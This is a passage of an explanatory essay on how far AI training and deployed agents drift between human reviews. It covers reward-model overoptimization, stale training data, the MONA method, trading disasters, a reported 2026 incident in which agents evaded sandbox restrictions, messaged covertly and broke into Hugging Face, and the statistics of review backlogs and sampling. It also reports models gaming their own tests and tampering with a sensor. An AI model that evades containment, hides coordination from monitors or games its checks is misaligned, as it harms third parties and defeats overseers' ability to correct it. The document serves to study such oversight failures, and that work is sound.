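| Updates | Chance of a long answer | KL of each update, added up | KL from the starting model |
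|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 70% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| 40 | 90% | 0.011 | 0.368 |

Adding up the KL of each update gives less than a thirtieth of the KL for the whole change. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so it has the same weakness as the squared penalty in the previous section. The square root of KL behaves more like a distance. The square roots for the 40 updates add up to 0.66, and the square root of the KL for the whole change is 0.61. Gao and colleagues therefore measure distance as d = √KL.

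How far the language model has moved is measured from its state before optimization. The human comparisons cover answers from around that starting point, so when the language model moves away from it, the reward model has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues wanted to track the true quality of the answers throughout training, but asking people that often would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

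They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The gold score, R, followed a different curve for each:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization against them could go farther before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing.

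During reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as expected when a model keeps moving in a consistent direction.

One experiment by Gao and colleagues comes close to testing whether distance matters more than pace. They added penalties of various strengths for KL divergence from the initial model. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but models at the same KL distance had about the same gold score whatever the penalty. However, their training algorithm also discourages large changes from a recent version of the model, which slows drift from the initial model. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why. Restraining individual updates may have some benefit that KL distance doesn't capture.

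KL is also a crude measure of how far a model has moved. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Some changes increase KL without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior considerably.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful distance depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the expected gain in true reward is at most

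σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, moving farther can't raise this ceiling, because the comparisons hold too little information to show which answers are better. That term grows very slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful distance.

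Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. All the comparisons involved answers from the original model, and Aouad and colleagues leave open how much a developer gains by collecting new ones as the model moves.

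### Renewing the judgments

Gao and colleagues did make a prediction about this. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the formula becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.379. In a single round, the true reward peaks at about 1.9 when d is about 5 and falls back to zero when d reaches 14, a KL of about 200. Splitting the same distance into two rounds of 7 would give a true reward of 3.7, and four rounds of 3.5 would give 7.4. In this formula, the result depends on the distance covered between renewals, not on the number of updates within a round.

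This prediction assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the last and that the distances moved in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues point out that it also can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds, because the reward would then grow without limit.

Wolf and colleagues ran the process for four rounds. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 or 160 million, and used a gold model with 7 billion in place of people. Each round began with new preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions. Optimization stopped while the new reward model was being prepared, so latency did not increase the distance the model moved. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

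In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, the models that restarted from the original language model each time kept positive scores even at high KL. The most successful version also trained each new reward model on all the judgments collected so far. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and every version still overoptimized to some extent. In each round, the reward model's scores again diverged from the gold scores when the language model moved far enough.

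New feedback was much less effective once a model had overoptimized. In some runs, each round continued from the previous round's model instead of the original. After these models overoptimized in the first two rounds, their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, despite new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the models' answers. Starting from a blend of old and new models helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

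The runs that continued from the last model most closely match Gao and colleagues' formula, and they did worst. They may have done worst because every round was long enough for serious overoptimization, in which case shorter rounds might have done better. The successful runs avoided the problem by discarding the overoptimized model and starting again from a saved copy.

### Training on stale answers

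Feedback can also go out of date when no person is involved. Developers often train models on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Long answers take time to generate, so in asynchronous reinforcement learning some machines generate them while others update the model. The model may have changed several times before an answer is used for training, as in gradient descent with delayed gradients. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while an answer is being generated from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits to be used. Developers can tightly limit the total lag, but some machines may then sit idle.

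The standard correction compares the current model with the older one that wrote the answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the trainer divides the probability the current model gives it by the probability the older model gave it. Training methods typically stop encouraging a change once it takes this ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, a technique called clipping. If a token's probability has risen from 20% to 26%, the ratio is 1.3, and the trainer no longer pushes it up. Clipping discourages too much total change since the answer was written, regardless of how many updates produced it. But the comparison restarts with each new batch of answers, so clipping does not limit how far the model moves after the last human judgments.

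The tolerable lag varies widely. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that allows a lag of up to three versions. Answers with a lag of one version were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes. The model was improving by only 0.113% per step, so answers three steps old should be at most 0.34% worse. This calculation multiplies the rate of change by the delay, as the effective step size does, but it covers only the quality of the old answers and not the effect of training on them.

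Longer lags can lower accuracy or make training collapse. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the trainer made 4, 8 or 16 updates on each batch of answers. Average accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for every method, with or without the paper's proposed correction. *GAC* (2026) tested lags of up to 32 with GRPO, a common method that scores several answers to the same problem against one another. Without correction, training collapsed completely at a lag of 32. At a lag of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.7% accuracy with the paper's own correction, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh answers. Rival corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), a diffusion language model remained largely stable through 24 updates on one batch. Its training method does not use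 a ratio that drifts as the model changes.

These numbers don't establish a general limit, because updates vary in size and each method responds differently. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), a model can still learn much from stale answers, but they do harm when the trainer keeps lowering the probability of tokens from poor answers that the current model is already unlikely to produce. *Stale but Stable* (2026) therefore applies tighter clipping only to the tokens with the greatest mismatch.

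A collapse may also come with little warning. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), repeated runs with different random seeds followed nearly identical curves and then all collapsed at the same batch, so bad luck in one run can't explain the collapse.

All these corrections deal only with late information, so they would not help a model that is optimizing a poor reward model.

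### Planning across reviews

Frequent feedback has another weakness if the system can influence it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the sum of all later rewards, so an early action can be reinforced for making a later evaluation easier to pass, even though each action may look harmless to the overseer who reviews it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this incentive. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on the reward for that step:

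reward = immediate result + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. The system can therefore learn long plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but training doesn't reward it for steps whose only benefit is a higher score at a later review.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, giving both methods the same feedback in each.

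- **Programming:** A language model wrote tests for a problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code scored well on those but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned a lower score in training and wrote better code.
- **Loan decisions:** A language model summarized an application and then decided on the loan without being allowed to consider nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly. When they changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, which shows that it had been using that information. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as is possible without considering nationality.
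- **Moving blocks:** In a small simulated grid, an agent had to push one block into a hole. The ordinary agent learned to tamper with the sensor and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

The grid experiments also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Longer horizons made tampering more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's approval was unreliable.

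MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the result when a fixed model completed the task, and the dependence on nationality returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) argues more generally that MONA may come to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning as approval relies more on outcomes.

Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, raised a harder case with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers. An overseer might correctly predict that a business plan will make money but not notice that it will do so dishonestly. Her approval would then reward the bad plan in advance. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought that someone who predicted the profit so well would be unlikely to miss how it was made. That seems reasonable if the overseer thinks through the plan herself, but less so if she relies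 on a forecasting system that reports only the expected profit.

MONA also does not address harm within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognized the test cases and simply returned the expected outputs, which takes no planning across steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to shrink each step to "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". Lindner suggested to Filan that developers might evaluate an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of a day, but a fast agent can change a great deal in an hour.

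A model with a short planning horizon can still drift far from its last feedback over thousands of updates against a reward model that nobody has renewed. Lindner told Filan that current RLHF is already "kind of" MONA, because developers usually train on one response at a time, yet Gao and colleagues found overoptimization in this kind of training.

### From the model to the world

During training, how far a model has moved since its feedback was last renewed predicts trouble better than the size of a single update does. Applying the same numbers to a system acting in the world would be a mistake.

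KL measures change in a model's probabilities, which can be very different from change in its surroundings. A deployed model with fixed parameters stays at zero KL from the version that was deployed, even if it sends a million messages a day. A small KL can also accompany a serious change. Suppose training raises the chance that an agent deletes a customer's files from one in a million actions to one in a thousand. The KL per action is about 0.006 nats, less than a third of the KL for moving from 50% to 60% long answers. At a million actions a day, the agent would go from about one deletion a day to about a thousand.

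The gold models also make review easier than it is in practice, because they judge every answer immediately and by a fixed standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, which more frequent labels would not close.

Mistakes in training are also unusually easy to undo. Wolf and colleagues could restore the original language model exactly, and they lost only computing time on the failed rounds. By contrast, reloading an agent's software does not reverse the payments it has sent.

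## Recorded cases: automated trading and AI agents

On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, was sending unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff tried to stop it by restoring the old software on seven servers where the new version was working properly, and those servers then began sending unwanted orders too. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million. These figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

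### A program that lost count

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares a customer had already received, and it didn't retest an old trading function that relied on the count. The fault had no effect for seven years because Knight no longer used that function. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. On August 1, orders meant for the new software triggered the old function on that server. Without a working count, the function kept trading after the customers' orders were complete.

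Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty function, but they led to 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second and an average of about 100 shares each. Knight limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. It would have been little help anyway, because an order can have a reasonable price even if nobody meant to place it.

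A limit on the total would have worked much better. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace they would have passed the limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The total would also have had to add the shares Knight owed to the shares it held, because subtracting them would have given a position of only $0.35 billion.

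From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally did not read messages of that kind. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed the positions growing. They could not quickly find the source, partly because their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and the program kept trading while they looked. They could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

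The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. The loss was so large because the faulty program traded so fast. Assuming every trade lost the average of $115, the program would have cost Knight about $310,000 in 45 minutes at one trade a second, and at its actual speed it would have cost about $50 million even if staff had disconnected it after five minutes. Once trading began, only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small.

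Knight's program had only lost its signal to stop and was not optimizing a proxy objective. The case therefore illustrates how far a fast system can go before a correction, but it provides little evidence about omitted attributes. A single disaster also can't show how often speed causes harm, and the same program ordinarily handled 1% or more of all trading in US stocks.

### A goal tied to trading volume

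The crash of May 6, 2010 involved an incomplete goal. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. This account follows MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of findings by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

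The program used trading volume as a stand-in for the number of contracts the market could absorb. This is often reasonable because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. The program sold faster because volume rose, although few new buyers had arrived.

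In a market like this, the program can respond to its own sales. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands r times within a minute. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, it sells 9% of that minute's volume, or 0.09 × (10,000 + rs), in the next. Its sales settle at 989 a minute with r = 1, 1,636 with r = 5 and 9,000 with r = 10. If r is above 1/0.09, or about 11.1, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The real market was more complicated, but there too the program's own sales could add to the volume that set its selling rate.

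The fund company had made a similar sale before, trading partly by hand and using programs that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it sold that many in 20 minutes. The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes and by another 1.7% in about the next 15 seconds.

Whether the program was fast depended on how many buyers were waiting. Early that morning, buy orders for the E-Mini totalled nearly $6 billion, or roughly 110,000 contracts. By 2:45 p.m. fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. Up to then the program had sold about 2,600 contracts a minute on average. At that pace it would have needed about 40 minutes to fill the morning's orders, but only 24 seconds to fill those left at 2:45. The safe distance had shrunk by a factor of about a hundred, much as the improvement neighbourhood shrank for the recommender in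 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices steadied and then rose. The safeguard stopped the crash without anyone having to understand it first. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and full findings on September 30, nearly five months after it.

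It is hard to say how much the pause helped, since nobody knows what prices would have done without it. The selling program continued until about 2:51, and it sold its last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause, while prices were rising. So the speed of the sales mattered mainly in relation to the number of buyers.

Pauses worked less well for individual stocks. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could look at what was happening. When these systems stopped around the same time, buyers disappeared from some stocks, and a few shares sold for a penny. Some firms switched to trading by hand but had to drop most of their stocks because they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. MarketWatch reports over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.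 The exchanges later took the unusual step of canceling all of these trades.

Regulators then introduced a trial rule that stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five. The rule works like the per-interval limits described earlier, except that it stops everyone at once.

Unlike Knight's system, this one did what its users had asked. People were watching the market throughout, so a lack of monitoring explains little. The harm came from selling at a rate that didn't depend on price while prices were falling faster than buyers could or would respond.

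### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The next case took place over days and weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. Agents got around both restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give these dates.

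| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to one of the evaluations, and they advise that there is no need to stop it |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff take the affected service offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
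| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |

The scale is clearer from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of July 13, the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of more than 550 an hour for about five days.

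Each message changed very little by itself, but together the messages let agents build on one another's work. The agents went on to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories. Unlike Knight's program, they were pursuing a proxy objective, a passing score on the test, and that score did not penalize harm to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's correction came too late to affect the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons it couldn't determine, and that activity on the board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. OpenAI began containment a week later. In the meantime, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster.

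According to the programmer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, agents took under 13 hours to gain control across several of Hugging Face's clusters. That is fast for a break-in but slow compared with Knight's 45 minutes. Someone who checked the agents' activity every hour could have stepped in partway through. Even someone who checked daily would have had two or three chances to step in between July 8, when agents regained internet access, and July 11, when the attack began.

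Missing monitoring and weak containment explain most of the delay. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly points to missed warning signs and significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team that noticed the messages in May had useful information, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not grasp its importance, so one group had the information and another had the power to act on it. On June 27, however, staff had both and chose to let the run continue. Stopping it then would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack.

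The repair on July 5 and 6 also shows that a correction can take effect and still fail. Staff closed the routes they knew about, but agents found others within about a day after the evaluations resumed.

Speed and numbers mattered more when people tried to understand what had happened. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review. They had to give much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable", and they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account, so most of the dates in the table rely on what the company reported. OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, according to CyberScoop.

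### A company that doubled its output

Most work by AI systems leads to no incident, so ordinary work is a better guide to how well review works from day to day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' productivity with AI within a year. Its chief technology officer chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which other people normally review before someone merges it into the program.

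The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among her colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. They could not just compare developers who used AI with those who didn't, because the early users already produced far more than their colleagues.

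Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience and reached double the original level after about nine months of use. The company as a whole came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not merely split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

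Each reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat. The share of pull requests that were merged can't have changed much either, since counting only merged ones barely altered the estimated gain.

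These results are encouraging. The company produced twice as much with less human attention to each change, and its records show no drop in quality. Perhaps automated review caught the faults that people would have caught, or the AI's code had few faults to begin with.

The reversal rate may also have stayed flat for less comforting reasons. Developers reverse only the faults they find, and people were looking less closely. AI wrote most of the code only towards the end of the study, which left little time for slow faults to appear. Even if quality did stay the same, a flat rate means more faults in total as the number of changes grows. If developers reverse 2% of changes, they have 20 to deal with at 1,000 changes and 40 at 2,000.

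The company's target was also a proxy objective. He and colleagues point out that the count of merged pull requests measured the speedup but not the shift in who reviewed the code. They also consider the company an unusually favorable case because it gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment. Its developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

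### Fast approval and missing review

Leading open-source AI projects show a similar strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined such projects up to June 2026. They found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with far fewer for accounts that run many automated agents. They argue that the volume of code may overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything an expert could not understand. In that case, better explanations from the AI would help only if they also saved reviewers time.

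Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that reviewers are falling behind. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster on average than those from people, and most agents' pull requests also received more comments. One would expect slower merges and fewer comments if reviewers were falling behind. But the difference in merge time was small, and some agents may get simpler tasks that need less review.

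A change can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. Among these, contributors with little or no responsibility for the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people write changes without AI, such contributors wait longer than core members.

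*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. An average over all pull requests can therefore hide the fact that some take reviewers more work while others get no review.

Automated reviewers don't remove the difference between human-written and bot-written pull requests. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), human-written pull requests were about 4% more likely to merge at any given moment if GitHub's AI reviewer had examined them, while bot-written ones were about 21% less likely. The study suggests that long-open pull requests may be a sign of overloaded reviewers, though they may also be more difficult or lower in quality.

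Merge times are therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers are keeping up. A growing workload lengthens the queue if reviewers examine every change, but if they approve changes without reading them, the queue stays short and the loss of scrutiny is harder to see.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a system takes 600 actions an hour and its review capacity, the number of actions its reviewers can properly examine, is 60 an hour. After eight hours the system has taken 4,800 actions and the reviewers have examined 480, leaving 4,320 waiting. If the reviewers work through these in order, they will reach the newest one after another 72 hours, or nine eight-hour working days.

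In general, the newest action waits

(actions per hour ÷ review capacity − 1) × hours of running

In this example the wait is nine times as long as the system has been running. A mistake made in the first minute is noticed within about ten minutes, while one made at the end of the eighth hour takes three days to notice. If the system keeps running meanwhile, it takes another 43,200 actions before anyone sees the mistake. Feedback latency therefore grows with use, and the effective step size grows with it.

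The designers could stop the system whenever the queue gets too long. To keep the wait under an hour, they would have to stop it after less than seven minutes. Over a day it could run only a tenth of the time, so most of its speed would be wasted. This is one reason companies are tempted to loosen review.

Waits can be long even if the reviewers have enough capacity on average, because actions tend to arrive in bunches. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, the average time until a review is finished, in hours, is

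1 ÷ (review capacity − actions per hour)

With a capacity of 60 an hour, the delay is 6 minutes at 50 actions an hour, 20 minutes at 57 and an hour at 59. A team working near capacity may therefore look efficient but be slow to notice a mistake.

Reviewers can avoid the queue by checking a random sample of actions as they happen. If they check one in ten, they have a 90% chance of missing any single mistake. They catch a repeated mistake on its tenth occurrence on average, however rare it is. That takes about 10 minutes if the mistake affects one action in ten, and nearly 17 hours if it affects one in 1,000. Ten occurrences may be tolerable if the mistake is small, but not if each one deletes a database.

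Sampling might have worked well on OpenAI's agents, because so many of them were doing the same thing. If there were 40,000 agents and 1,200 of them used the message board, someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one from those 1,200. She would still have needed to read a very long transcript carefully enough to notice the message board.

Smaller samples have worse odds of catching a problem. Anthropic's reviewers looked at about 50 of the 100,000 records that automated monitors flagged each week. If they had picked those records at random, a repeated problem would have appeared in 2,000 flagged records, on average, before they saw one. They presumably look at the most worrying records first, which helps as long as the monitors rank them well.

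Reviewers can also keep up by skimming. If they spend six seconds on each action instead of a minute, they can look at all 600. If the share of visible mistakes they recognize falls from 90% to 9%, they catch no more than they did by sampling. If it falls only to 30%, they catch more. The share probably falls most for mistakes that take some thought to see, and no one can tell from an approval without comment how carefully the reviewer read the change.

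Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors sample important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on that piece until they had corrected the problem. This would catch teams that approve work they don't understand, but only for the pieces the auditors choose, and often after the work has had some effect.

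One person could not have followed the three incidents action by action with any of these methods. The last row of the table shows how many 40-hour weeks that person would have needed at one action a minute. For the crash, each contract counts as one action.

| | Knight Capital | Crash of May 6, 2010 | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per action | About 100 shares | One contract, about $55,000 | One message or file, apart from commands |
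| Number of actions | 4 million | 75,000, of which 35,000 came before the pause | Over 70,000 |
| Time until someone understood | Staff saw the positions at the open but could not quickly find the source | Nearly five months to the full findings | 12 days from renewed internet access |
| Time until it stopped | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes from the start of selling to the pause | About 5 days until the attack faded, 12 until containment |
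| Total change | $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, over $460 million lost | Price fall of over 5% in under five minutes, then a recovery | Code run on dozens of servers, four private repositories copied |
| Role of speed | Made the loss large | Main cause, given how few buyers there were | Secondary |
| Role of missing oversight | Let the fault through and delayed the stop | Small, but the program ignored price | Main cause of the delay |
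| Time to examine every action | 32 years | 31 weeks | 29 weeks |

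## Whether the world changes as fast as the machine acts

Knight's orders changed its positions as soon as the exchanges filled them. Many other actions take much longer to change the world. A program can design a thousand chairs in an hour, but the chairs in people's homes stay the same until factories make the new ones and customers buy them. If most of the world works like this, a system can act quickly while its rate of change (ε) stays low, and its reviewers have plenty of time.

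### The case for a slow world

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will take decades to have its full effect, even if its abilities improve quickly. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so they still expect it to transform the economy. But first companies have to turn new abilities into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

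*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so individuals, firms and governments get many chances to shape the result. It also argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

Their evidence is about how much people use AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and they describe people choosing whether to use a tool. An agent that already has access to a company's systems can act without waiting for each person it affects to make that choice.

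In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new abilities now reach users immediately, without the gradual rollout that used to give people time to adjust. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Narayanan went further in a September 2026 note. He still expects people to remain a bottleneck, because some work is hard to specify as a task and hand over, but he now calls this bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". In his view, people don't have to check every task as long as the whole process has enough points for oversight. A closed loop of self-improvement could remove those points, and he thinks regulators should target such loops. On this account, people may have to protect the bottleneck rather than simply rely on it.

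### From code to users

Software is a good test of the objection because AI has sped up the first stage of the work so much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data to identify when each developer began using three kinds of AI tool. The first completes code as the developer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on a task the developer assigns.

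Demirer and colleagues compared each new user with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have misled because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The two developers had to be about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The table gives the combined effect of all three kinds of tool.

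| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to the machine's output X and human effort H, this implies

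output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If X becomes infinite, output rises by 26%. (The equal weights are invented, but any fixed human share sets a similar ceiling.)

The effect seems to shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and little in SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. Perhaps the extra applications were poor, or people need more time to find them. The data can't separate these explanations.

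This is strong evidence for the objection, because an estimate of the change in the world based on the number of commits would have been far too high. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a change can take effect without a customer choosing it. Releases and downloads also measure what developers were trying to produce, and an omitted attribute may change much faster than sales do. Seventeen times as much code might bring many more security flaws or much more maintenance, even if hardly anyone downloads the result.

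Some of the work that limits productivity also protects against mistakes. A person who reviews code before release slows it down, but her review is also a chance for feedback. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. Little is lost if the code really is better, but if companies just stop reviewing it, output will rise and there will be fewer chances to correct a mistake.

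### When slow effects help

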